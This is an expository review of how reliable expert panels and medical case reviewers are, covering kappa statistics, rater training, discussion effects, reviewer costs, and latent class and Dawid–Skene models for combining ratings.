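Washington and colleagues (2003) compared three panels that met in person with one that worked entirely by mail. Kappa between the two methods was 0.57 for judging coronary revascularisation inappropriate, 0.70 for judging hysterectomy inappropriate and 0.76 for judging revascularisation necessary. Only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases, and no revascularisation cases, were rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate by the other. The mail panel agreed with the others about as well as panels that meet agree among themselves,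 so meetings evidently do not account for most of the agreement between panels.

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery* (1999) compared a panel of ophthalmologists with two panels of mixed specialties, one that met and one that worked by mail. All three panels rated 2,894 scenarios, and the study then matched the charts of 1,020 real operations to these scenarios.

| | Ophthalmologists | Mixed panel that met | Mixed panel by mail |
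|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios: inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Operations: appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |
| Operations: uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Operations: inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

Across the full list, the two mixed panels judged surgery inappropriate in similar numbers of scenarios, and the ophthalmologists in almost none. For the real operations, the mail panel differed from the other two. The pattern changed because the 1,020 operations fell into only 259 of the scenarios. The weighted kappa of 0.53 for the three panels covers the full list, so it mostly reflects agreement about scenarios that none of these operations fell into. There was only one panel of each kind, so the study also cannot show whether the mail panel differed because it never met or because of its particular members.

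*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviews 37 studies of the method in surgery. It reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 for test–retest reliability and 0.52 to 0.83 for agreement between panels. The range for agreement between panels covers the same heart and hysterectomy procedures as the 1998 study, and its lowest and highest values match two of that study's three kappas, so it adds little independent confirmation. Shekelle was also an author of both papers.

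In *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness of spinal manipulation*, Herman, Whitley and colleagues (2019) brought two expert panels back after almost three years, one on chronic back pain and the other on chronic neck pain. Working at home, the panellists changed only 3 to 4 per cent of their ratings, and their final ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals. Because they had their old ratings in front of them, the study shows that they saw little reason to change their minds, but not that they would have given the same ratings from scratch.

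Agreement also rose at the back pain panel's second meeting, which did not force a consensus. In the 450 scenarios where patients had not yet tried other treatment, the share rated with agreement rose from 18 to 39 per cent. The number classified as appropriate rose only from 75 to 76, and the number classified as inappropriate from 57 to 60. One panellist missed the meeting, which may explain part of the rise in agreement.

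### Why panels agree more than single reviewers

These kappas are mostly well above Goldman's average of 0.31 for two physicians rating the quality of care. The comparison is not quite fair, because panels rate scenarios and reviewers rate real cases, but there are good reasons to expect more agreement in panels.

Averaging is probably the most important reason for the panels' advantage over single reviewers, and could explain most of it. If one expert's rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of nine independent ratings has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the heart panels' kappas of 0.52 and 0.83 measured the reliability of nine-person averages, the same formula would give a single panellist a reliability of only 0.11 to 0.35, no better than that of a single reviewer of case notes. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because panellists influence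 one another at the meeting and sorting their ratings into two classes discards information.

In *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* (2011), Chan, Brindis and colleagues asked 85 cardiologists to rate 68 scenarios that an official panel had already rated. The group's median rating put 84 per cent of the scenarios in the same class as the panel, but individual cardiologists' agreement with the panel ranged from almost none (weighted kappa 0.05) to good (0.76). For 7 of the 10 scenarios that the panel considered inappropriate, the cardiologists did not agree with one another closely enough to meet the study's standard.

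Written scenarios should also help panellists agree, because they all start from the same facts. The doctors in the English weekend study often listed different errors after reading the same notes, whereas a panellist reads only a few lines and does not have to look for errors. But the cardiologists in Chan and colleagues' study also judged written scenarios, and some of them still hardly agreed with the panel.

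Panellists also do not know how the patient fared, because scenarios leave out the outcome. A death without ventilation therefore can't lead them to rate ventilation more favourably. This should make their ratings more accurate but may not raise agreement, since outcome bias can push reviewers towards the same judgement.

### Panel members, new evidence and matching patients to scenarios

Averaging cannot remove an opinion that most of the panel shares. Fitch and colleagues report that physicians who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, followed by physicians in related specialties and then primary care doctors. The cataract surgeons fit this pattern. They may know best how patients do after the operation, but they also have the most reason to believe in it. Fitch and colleagues therefore recommend panels that mix specialties, though someone still has to decide how many members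 come from each.

Experts' employers and locations may also affect their judgements. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed physicians about the use of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. The physicians agreed with an expert panel about most scenarios, but those from New York and those who worked for health maintenance organisations considered angiography less appropriate than others did. Adding members to a panel would not correct such differences if the new members had the same background. Herman and colleagues cite earlier work in which reliability fell when panels had fewer than six members and improved little beyond 12.

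Criteria also go out of date. Angioplasty became a different treatment once stents came into wide use, so criteria set after that would be unfair to doctors who had treated patients earlier. New trials can also overturn ratings, although in one well-known case they did not. When a panel rated surgery to clear narrowed neck arteries in 1984, it had only one randomised trial to go on. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30 per cent of actual operations, and contradicted none. This is good evidence that a panel can extrapolate sensibly, but the trials did not test the ratings for the other 70 per cent of operations.

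Someone also has to match each patient to a scenario, and the kappas between panels don't measure errors in this matching. In a Spanish study of heart procedures, staff extracted more than 200 pieces of information from each chart, and a computer program reduced them to the 12 variables that defined the scenarios. Where information was missing, the researchers sometimes made assumptions that favoured rating the procedure as appropriate. A Swiss study of back surgery found that the records did not contain enough information to classify patients at all.

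Even a complete record can be wrong. Leape, Park and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of Variability in the Interpretation of Coronary Angiograms*, had three specialists re-read the angiograms of 308 patients without knowing the original readings. The specialists found no significant disease in 16 per cent of the arteries that the first readers had considered significantly diseased. When the researchers applied the same panel criteria to the specialists' readings, between 17 and 33 per cent of bypass cases moved from necessary or appropriate to uncertain or inappropriate.

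Current criteria have the same limitation. The American cardiology societies still have one group write scenarios and an independent panel rate them. The *2023 Multimodality Appropriate Use Criteria for the Detection and Risk Assessment of Chronic Coronary Disease* acknowledges that its scenarios do not fully capture every clinical factor. More detailed scenarios would describe patients better, but the list would be longer and matching each patient to a scenario would be harder. To match the woman with COPD to her scenario, a reviewer would have to decide from the notes whether she was tiring, and the lung specialist and the geriatrician could easily disagree about that.

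## Training, discussion and additional reviewers

A hospital can try to get more consistent verdicts without changing its criteria by training its reviewers, having them discuss their disagreements, or having more of them read each case. Training has done little to improve agreement in most controlled tests. Discussion makes the participants agree more with each other, but a different group may reach a different verdict. Adding reviewers who work independently makes the result more repeatable, but it is often expensive.

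### What training involves

Reviewers usually practise on sample cases and compare their ratings. In Manaseki-Holland and colleagues' studies of deaths, reviewers also learned to consult the same parts of the notes and heard where their colleagues drew the line between good and poor care. The British reviewers rated practice cases at home between two sessions. The trainers accepted differences of opinion but wanted to remove disagreement caused by misunderstanding the form or missing a page. A single review still had a reliability of only 0.23 to 0.27. There was no untrained group, so reliability might have been lower without the training.

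Most controlled tests of training come from medical education, where doctors score trainees' performance. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) describes four approaches. Rater error training warns raters about habits such as letting one strong impression influence every score. Behavioural observation training teaches them to record what someone did before judging it. Performance dimension training explains what each part of the form covers. Frame-of-reference training teaches what standard of performance each score stands for, often by having raters score examples and discuss them. For example, a trainer might describe a patient like the woman with COPD and explain why an eight-hour wait for the next blood test deserves a 2.

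Frame-of-reference training has a good record in other fields, mainly in rating how well people do their jobs. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a meta-analysis of 29 studies with more than four times as many, and confirmed that the training makes ratings more accurate. Accuracy here usually means closeness to a score that experts have agreed on. One experiment tested the parts of the training separately. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice added to the gain. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate.

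### Controlled tests in medicine

The results in medicine are weaker. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies that compared doctors with and without training, or before and after it, and ten showed no effect. Two of the other four showed an improvement in the quality of written reports on trainees, not in agreement or accuracy. Another tested a four-day workshop that, according to Vergis and colleagues, improved agreement for eight months. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, describe what is apparently the same trial, but say the workshop made assessors stricter and hardly narrowed the range of their scores.

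A trial at an American academic medical centre shows why a control group matters. Researchers randomly assigned 31 doctors to a workshop that combined all four approaches or to a waiting list. Four weeks later, the ICC had risen from 0.40 to 0.43 in the trained group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the untrained one, and the difference was not significant. The researchers also compared ratings of real encounters with patients in the years before and after the workshop, without a control group. The ICC rose from 0.18 to 0.34, but the typical error in a score stayed about the same, so the ICC probably rose because the performances differed more in the second year.

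Uncontrolled studies can report much larger gains. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. The instrument was new and had defined elements, so the training may simply have taught raters what its items meant.

In the largest recent test, Yeates and colleagues randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools to score videos of students with or without 35 minutes of preparation. The prepared examiners first scored two other students on the same task, saw an expert panel's scores and reasons, and discussed them. Their scores then differed from the group average by a median of 3.02 points out of 27, compared with 2.51 for the other examiners, but this difference was not significant.

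The preparation did help with a student whom the panel had narrowly failed. Of the prepared examiners, 37 per cent failed this student, compared with 21 per cent of the others (odds ratio 2.13, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 4.21). They were also slightly less likely to pass a good student (89 against 94 per cent). The second difference could easily be due to chance, but together the two could also mean that the prepared examiners had become a little stricter with everyone. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies and also found inconsistent effects, stricter examiners in several studies, and benefits mostly near the pass mark.

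More training may work better, but the evidence conflicts. Yeates and colleagues cite a programme of six hours over three months that moderately reduced the variation between assessors, and they suspect that the total amount of training matters. Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of training and its effect. Confidence rose after the preparation in the British trial and after the American workshop, although agreement did not improve in either.

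These raters all watched the same short performance. Reviewers of case notes must also find the important events in a long record, so training in where to look might help them more.

### Trained nurses with explicit items

Training looks much more effective when reviewers apply explicit criteria. *Methodology to Improve Data Quality from Chart Review*, by Cassidy, Marsh and colleagues, describes audits at a Pennsylvania health plan. Ten nurses, with an average of eight years' experience of this work, checked charts for items such as immunisations and cervical smears, and a specialist nurse independently checked a sample of their charts. In 2000, kappa was 1.0 for 17 of the 21 measures. Kappa is actually undefined for four of those 17, because the published figures for expected agreement are 1.00, but the nurses still gave the same answers as the specialist.

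The plan retrained the nurses whenever a measure did badly. Kappa for smears rose from 0.50 in 1997 to 1.0 a year later, and for check-ups of children aged three to six it rose from 0.37 to 1.0. But the plan also changed its data collection at the same time. For example, the immunisation form began to require the date instead of only whether the child had been immunised, and later a laptop program counted an item as met only if all the required data were present. The worst measures in any year would also tend to improve by chance. Training probably helped the nurses find details such as dates, but for the lung specialist and the geriatrician to agree, they would have to change their minds about what good care is.

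### What discussion does

Discussion might reduce disagreement, because one reviewer may have seen something that the other overlooked. In a test of this published in 2000, 13 board-certified physicians completed 741 structured reviews of 95 records. The patients all had a serious problem in hospital that showed up in laboratory tests, such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. Each physician rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the earlier care was. They then met in pairs, checked the facts, discussed their differences and rated the record again.

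The researchers compared each physician's ratings with their partner's and with those of physicians in other pairs who had read the same record.

| | Care caused the problem | Overall quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, before discussion | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Same pair, after discussion | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Different pairs, before discussion | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Different pairs, after discussion | 0.40 | 0.17 |

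Discussion greatly improved agreement within pairs but made almost no difference to agreement between pairs, and the researchers called the improvement illusory.

Suppose the lung specialist persuades the geriatrician that the woman with COPD needed a mask at ten o'clock, and both rate her care as poor. In a second pair, the geriatrician persuades the lung specialist that waiting was reasonable. The reviewers within each pair now fully agree, but the rating depends on which pair reviews the case. If discussion had mainly corrected oversights, both pairs would have moved towards the same facts, and agreement between the pairs would have risen too.

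The figures for overall quality give a rough estimate of how discussion changed the ratings. Before discussion, about 14 per cent of the variance was common to all the physicians, 21 per cent was shared only within pairs, and 65 per cent was individual. After discussion, the shares were 17, 41 and 42 per cent, so most of the fall in individual variance was matched by a rise in variance shared only within pairs.

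Given these shares, the average of a pair's ratings would correlate with another pair's average at about 0.21 before discussion and 0.22 after it. For pairs of physicians who had never worked together and did not discuss the records, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a slightly higher correlation of 0.25. The members of a pair agreed unusually well even before they discussed a record, probably because they had learned each other's standards on earlier ones.

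Researchers still report agreement after discussion as if it showed that a method was reliable. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently reviewed 35 records and agreed with the original review on 30, a kappa of 0.59. After further review they reached consensus on all 35, and the study reports final agreement of 100 per cent. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, kappas between three reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they rated the cases again. Neither result shows what different reviewers would have decided.

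Discussion does not necessarily bring larger groups to agreement. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* collected anonymous verdicts on 22 cases from an average of 49 surgeons and trainees per case. After group discussion, an average of 50 per cent found some problem with the quality of a given case. Trainees were more likely than senior surgeons to see a problem with a physician's care, but senior surgeons were more likely to call the care controversial or inappropriate. Anonymity may have made it easier for people to keep their own opinions than it would be in a face-to-face discussion with one colleague.

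Discussion can still reveal that a reviewer missed a blood result or misread a question, which is its main purpose in RAND/UCLA panel meetings. A hospital can keep that benefit by recording each reviewer's rating before the discussion and using those first ratings to measure reliability.

### What extra reviewers cost

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of independent reviews needed for a reliability of 0.80. The table applies it to a hospital that reviews 200 deaths a year. It assumes each review takes 1.6 hours, the average for the malpractice files that Studdert and colleagues studied.

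| Reliability of one review | Reviews per death | Reviews per year | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 2,400 | 3,840 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 1,200 | 1,920 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 600 | 960 |

The work in the top row would occupy about two doctors full time. Training that raised the reliability of one review from 0.25 to 0.40 would save 1,920 hours a year, while six hours of training for 40 reviewers would take only 240, so even an expensive programme would be worthwhile if it worked. Adding just one reviewer helps less. *Reliability of medical audit in quality assessment of medical care*, the study of heart patients in which agreement ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, suggests combining the judgements of two or more reviewers. Two reviewers would raise those figures to between 0.33 and 0.75.

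The calculation fails if the reviewers make the same errors. Suppose that 25 of the 100 points of variance come from real differences between cases, 15 from opinions about particular cases that all lung specialists share, and 60 from individual reviewers. Two lung specialists' ratings would then correlate at 0.40, and the hospital would conclude from the table that six lung specialists were enough. Another six lung specialists would reproduce their average rating with a reliability of 0.80. But if geriatricians had different shared opinions that were equally strong, the average rating of six geriatricians would correlate with the lung specialists' average at only 0.50. Even an unlimited number of reviewers from each specialty would raise that correlation only to 0.63.

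*Peer review of the quality of care* found systematic differences between doctors and nurse practitioners as reviewers, so averaging the ratings of a panel drawn from one profession would not remove that profession's bias. Extra reviewers are therefore more useful if they come from different professions, specialties and hospitals, although the measured agreement between them will probably be lower.

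### Averages, votes and a third reviewer

The best way to combine reviews depends partly on how accurate each one is. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 trained physicians read the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital. The physicians rated on a six-point scale whether medical care was the cause, and a rating of 4 or more counted as an adverse event. The median kappa between two physicians was 0.26. One physician found adverse events in 7 per cent of the cases and another in 68 per cent. The physicians did not unanimously find an adverse event in any case.

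Nobody knew the right answers, so Forster and colleagues used a statistical model to find the accuracy that best fit the pattern of votes. An average physician recognised 64 per cent of true adverse events and correctly cleared 83 per cent of the other cases. If slightly under half of the cases are true adverse events, as in this sample, and reviewers' errors are independent, the usual rules would perform as follows.

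| Rule | Average reviews per case | True events found | Other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 64% | 83% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 70% | 92% |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 2.4 | 70% | 92% |
| All three must find an event | 3 | 26% | 99.5% |

Sending only disputed cases to a third reviewer gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three with about a fifth fewer reviews, because a third vote cannot change the result when the first two reviewers agree. The third reviewer should not know the earlier verdicts, or even that the case is disputed, since either could affect their answer. A hospital could mix in some undisputed cases to hide which ones need a deciding vote.

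Averaging uses more of the information in the ratings than a majority vote does. On the six-point scale, ratings of 6, 3 and 3 average 4, which counts as an adverse event, although two of the three reviewers voted against it. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, which does not count, although two voted for it. An average reflects how sure each reviewer is, which helps when a hospital wants to rank cases or compare groups, but it also gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. In the study by Forster and colleagues, four physicians had a median rating of 1 and another had a median of 5, so it would be sensible to adjust for each reviewer's severity before averaging. Using a third reviewer only for disputes reduces the number of ratings needed, but a third rating could have changed the average even when the first two matched.

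A reviewer's vote that an adverse event occurred is weaker evidence when such events are rare. Given the reviewer accuracy that Forster and colleagues estimated, an adverse event in their sample is about 85 per cent likely if two of three reviewers vote for it, and 98 per cent likely if all three do. If only one case in 20 were a true adverse event, these probabilities would fall to 24 and 74 per cent. Forster and colleagues advise adding a fourth reviewer when one of three dissents and the hospital wants 95 per cent certainty. In their sample, three positive votes out of four are just enough to reach that level.

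Some of the model's results are also strangely certain. If only 14 of the 30 physicians call a case an adverse event, the model puts the probability that it was one at more than 99 per cent, because under the model a case without an adverse event should get only about five mistaken votes. But the model allows only two kinds of case, and Forster and colleagues acknowledge that care may contribute to a bad outcome by degrees. A case that splits physicians almost evenly might be one where care was partly to blame. The model also cannot detect an error that all the physicians share.

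Forster and colleagues also suggest testing physicians on a set of practice cases and choosing those who perform well, which would reduce the number of reviews needed. Experience, country of practice and attitudes to patient safety did not predict physicians' ratings, so a hospital would have to test them directly. However, the only answer key for the practice cases is other physicians' opinions, so a geriatrician who judged patients like the woman with COPD correctly, but disagreed with most of the other physicians, would fail the test.

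## Telling an ambiguous case from an unreliable reviewer

A hospital needs to know what caused a split verdict before it blames anyone for it. The lung specialist and the geriatrician could disagree about the woman with COPD for four reasons. One may have read the notes carelessly. One may be harsh or lenient with every doctor. The question may be vague, so that one takes "acceptable care" to mean what a good specialist would do and the other takes it to mean what an ordinary doctor on call would do. Or they may understand the question and the facts in the same way but disagree about when a tiring patient needs a mask.

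### Four causes and how to check for them

| Cause of the split | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A careless reviewer | The same person rereads the case weeks later | The verdict changes |
| A harsh or lenient reviewer | Several people review the same batch of cases | One person's ratings are higher or lower throughout |
| A vague criterion | Someone rewords the criterion and the reviewers rate again | The split shrinks |
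| A case on which informed experts differ | All three of the above | The split remains |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives invented examples of careless and consistent errors by annotators, the people who label data for AI systems. One annotator correctly accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but rejects it on a second reading. Another, who lacks medical knowledge, rejects a true claim about vitamin D both times. A single round of labels would show at most one wrong answer from each annotator, so a second reading is needed to distinguish the careless error from the consistent one. But a repeated verdict does not prove that the reviewer was careful, because a reviewer may skip the same page both times.

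Overlapping assignments can clearly reveal differences in raters' severity. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored the same 449 days of chatbot behaviour. One rater averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 for pairs that included this rater and 0.91 to 0.95 for the other pairs. If each rater had scored different days, the high average could have been due to the days instead of the rater.

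A vague criterion can lead reviewers to repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, like the chiropractors who could not agree on whether a form was complete. The same pattern appears when some reviewers are stricter than others or have settled opinions about a case. To find out whether the wording is the cause, the hospital has to reword the criterion and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

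Diagnosing the fourth cause requires ruling out the others and checking that the reviewers noticed the same facts. RAND's panels do this check by discussing the scenarios before the second round of ratings. Asking reviewers to mark the evidence behind each verdict takes less work. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed a dataset in which annotators classified online posts and highlighted the words that justified their choice. On disputed posts, the average overlap between two annotators' highlights was 0.586 when they chose different labels and 0.568 when they chose the same one, where 1 means identical highlights. The annotators were therefore mostly weighing the same words differently. If both physicians marked the ten o'clock blood result, the hospital could rule out that one had missed it.

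Running all these checks on every case would be expensive. A hospital could start with the cases that reviewers call close, because close cases accounted for most of the disagreement among the physicians who reviewed malpractice claims.

### A committee that judged the same deaths twice

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues had a committee at a Dutch hospital review 50 deaths again, without access to its earlier verdicts. For each death, one of the committee's nine specialists reads the record and presents it to at least three others. The committee consults the doctors who treated the patient before making a final decision.

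The committee found adverse events in 25 of the records the first time and 28 the second time, and 22 records were in both groups. Agreement was 82 per cent, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement on whether the adverse event was potentially preventable was only 65 per cent, with a kappa of 0.32.

The same specialist presented the record both times for 31 deaths, and a different specialist presented it the second time for the other 19. Klein and colleagues call these comparisons intra-rater and inter-rater respectively, although the committee made the decision in both.

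| | Same presenter (intra-rater) | Different presenter (inter-rater) |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event: agreement | 81% of 31 | 84% of 19 |
| Adverse event: kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.66 (0.30 to 1) |
| Preventability: agreement | 83% of 12 | 45% of 11 |
| Preventability: kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.18 to 1) | 0.03 (0 to 0.55) |

The paper reports 57 per cent agreement on preventability when the presenter was the same, but this must be an error. Its other figures are consistent only with 10 matching verdicts out of 12, or 83 per cent, which also gives the published kappa of 0.64.

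Changing the presenter made no difference to whether the committee found an adverse event, but it seems to have strongly affected whether the committee judged the event preventable. Carelessness would have lowered agreement even when the presenter stayed the same, so the presenters probably had settled views and passed them on to the committee. This evidence is weak, because the comparison covers only 23 cases and the two confidence intervals overlap.

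Two of the other causes may also have contributed. Seven of the eight verdicts that changed went from preventable to not preventable, so the committee may have become more lenient between the two rounds. Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of preventability. They did not try a new definition, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement it would have removed.

### Hidden classes of death

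Researchers use latent class models to try to separate reviewers' errors from real differences between cases when there is no answer key. The models assume that each case belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that the class determines how likely a reviewer is to give each rating. A computer searches for the class sizes and rating probabilities that best reproduce the ratings reviewers gave.

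Kobewka and colleagues fitted a model with two classes to ratings of 480 deaths in Ottawa. Each death had four ratings, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the patient would have left hospital alive with care of an accepted standard. The researchers sorted the ratings into four bands, and the top two are combined here.

| Rating from any one reviewer | "Possibly preventable" class (8.4% of deaths) | "Nonpreventable" class (91.6% of deaths) |
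|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 50% | 97% |
| 26 to 50 | 25% | 2% |
| Above 50 | 25% | 0.6% |

Suppose three reviewers rate a death below 25 and the fourth rates it at 60. The probability that a death is in the "possibly preventable" class and gets this pattern of ratings is 0.084 × 0.50³ × 0.25 = 0.0026. The probability that it is in the other class and gets the same pattern is 0.916 × 0.97³ × 0.006 = 0.0050. The death therefore has a 34 per cent chance of being in the "possibly preventable" class. With two ratings below 25 and two above 50, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

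The second result is that a death can be classified with near certainty even when the reviewers are evenly split on it. The researchers had hoped to find a class of deaths that most reviewers rated as preventable, but they found none. Their 8.4 per cent could be preventable deaths that inattentive reviewers missed, or deaths on which informed physicians differ. Both would produce the same ratings, and no reviewer rated the same death twice.

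The size of the "possibly preventable" class also depends on the researchers' choices. Kobewka (2016) varied the number of classes in *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals*, a thesis on the same data. The "possibly preventable" class contained 6.2 to 14.6 per cent of deaths when there were two classes, and 1.1 to 4.9 per cent when there were three.

One harsh reviewer also raised the estimate, which falls from 8.4 per cent to 6.0 per cent without that physician's 120 ratings. The physician rated 36 per cent of deaths above 10, while the most lenient reviewer did so for 5 per cent. The deaths were assigned at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

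All 13 reviewers also rated ten fictional deaths, five of which Kobewka had written to be highly preventable. In one of the five, a doctor's action had killed the patient, and every rating was between 90 and 100. The other four involved a failure to act, and the ratings for one of them ranged from 0 to 95. The harsh reviewer was only the third harshest on these five cases. Another physician rated two of the cases 0 and 1, although most colleagues gave both at least 50. That physician may have been careless or may have had a considered objection, and only a second reading could have shown which.

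The paper and the thesis both give a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for four. These figures are incompatible under the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives 4 × 0.14 / (1 + 3 × 0.14) = 0.39 for four reviewers. The formula gives 0.68 for 13 reviewers, the number in the study, so the published 0.68 may be the reliability of the average across all 13. The 0.14 is more believable because the model's own estimates imply a kappa of about 0.18 between two reviewers who each say whether the chance of preventing a death was above one half. An average of four ratings in this study therefore probably had a reliability of about 0.4.

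### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Kobewka and colleagues' model gives every reviewer the same error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates separately, even when nobody knows the right answers. The method works in four steps:

1. Guess the right answer for each case, for example by majority vote.
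2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common each answer is and how often each reviewer gets it wrong.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the results stop changing.

Suppose the lung specialist, the geriatrician and a surgeon all judge the same 200 cases. They agree on 90. The geriatrician is the odd one out on 42, the surgeon on another 42 and the lung specialist on 26. In each of these groups, half the majority verdicts are "poor" and half are "acceptable".

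If the majority is always right, the specialist is right in 174 cases (87 per cent) and each of the others in 158 (79 per cent). Now take a case that only the specialist calls poor. Poor and acceptable care are equally common, so the odds that the care was really poor are:

(0.87 / 0.13) × (0.21 / 0.79)² = 0.47

This is a probability of 32 per cent, whereas under the majority vote the case counted as certainly acceptable. After many more rounds, the estimates settle at an accuracy of 90 per cent for the specialist and 70 per cent for each of the others. The odds are then (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.30 / 0.70)² = 1.65, or a probability of 62 per cent, so the specialist's verdict outweighs those of both colleagues combined.

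The specialist does better in the calculation only because the other two agree with the specialist more often than with each other. Forster and colleagues used a model of this kind on their 30 physicians, and write that "agreement defines accuracy". They estimated that individual physicians recognised between 6 and 93 per cent of true adverse events.

These estimates can still help distinguish a strict reviewer from one who is judging something different from the others. One physician found an adverse event in 27 per cent of the cases that the model classified as true events and in 2 per cent of the rest. This reviewer seems to have looked for the same thing as everyone else but required stronger evidence. Another physician found an adverse event in 6 per cent of the true events and 8 per cent of the rest. Strictness cannot explain that pattern, because this reviewer's positive verdicts were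 almost unrelated to anyone else's.

### When the minority has a reason

The algorithm assumes every case has one true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a second key assumption, that reviewers' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. Reviewers from the same specialty could easily violate this assumption by making the same mistakes.

Suppose two geriatricians and a lung specialist review 100 cases. All three agree that care was poor in 40 cases and acceptable in 40. The other 20 patients were tiring and close to the threshold for mask ventilation, but none received it. The lung specialist calls the care of all 20 poor, and both geriatricians call it acceptable. The algorithm classifies the care of these 20 patients as acceptable with certainty. It estimates that the geriatricians never make mistakes and that the specialist wrongly rates a third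 of acceptable care as poor (20 of 60 cases). With two lung specialists and one geriatrician, it would classify the care of the same 20 patients as poor with equal certainty, and rate the geriatrician as the inaccurate reviewer.

A known weakness of the method is that it can estimate a reviewer's error rate as exactly zero. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, call such estimates implausible and avoid them by starting from a weak assumption that every reviewer makes some mistakes. That assumption would make the algorithm less certain about the 20 patients, but it would still favour whichever specialty had more reviewers.

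A majority vote would also adopt the larger group's verdict, but it would not label the minority inaccurate and discount its verdicts on other cases. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, point out that majority voting is robust when the statistical model is wrong, whereas the Dawid–Skene method may lose accuracy. *AGORA* (2026), which compares ways to combine the scores of AI judges, adds that the method assumes separate classes, which is the wrong model if quality is continuous. Quality of care probably is continuous, so the method is better suited to judging whether a patient had an infection than how good the care was.

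Some researchers reject the search for a single answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) credits Aroyo and Welty with the idea that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted as more people rated the same text. On this view, the hospital learns more from a report that seven of 12 physicians called the woman's care poor than from the word "poor" alone. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that agreement statistics encourage teams to remove dissenters, because doing so is an easy way to raise the scores. Removing dissenters can discard the views of particular groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that annotators seemed to follow when judging safety, and found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged some material the majority had labelled safe.

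These are good reasons to keep the individual ratings, but an even split does not prove that a case is ambiguous. Ten reviewers might split five to five because each has a firm opinion, or because all ten are guessing. Adding reviewers would not show which explanation is right, because guessers would stay evenly split too. But if the same ten people reread the case, those with firm opinions would repeat their verdicts and about half of the guessers would change theirs. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether a set of labels looks more like attempts at one shared truth or like a separate truth for each annotator.

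### Three psychiatrists and one criterion

A single disagreement between reviewers can have several causes at once. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The ICC for a single rater was only 0.087 to 0.295 across eight criteria, even though the psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples.

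The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly the response conveyed the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. From these numbers alone, the first psychiatrist looks like a harsh reviewer.

Interviews suggested instead that the two psychiatrists interpreted the criterion differently. The first gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The criterion was vague, and a more specific question, such as "Does the response state that it comes from an AI?", would probably have brought their marks much closer together.

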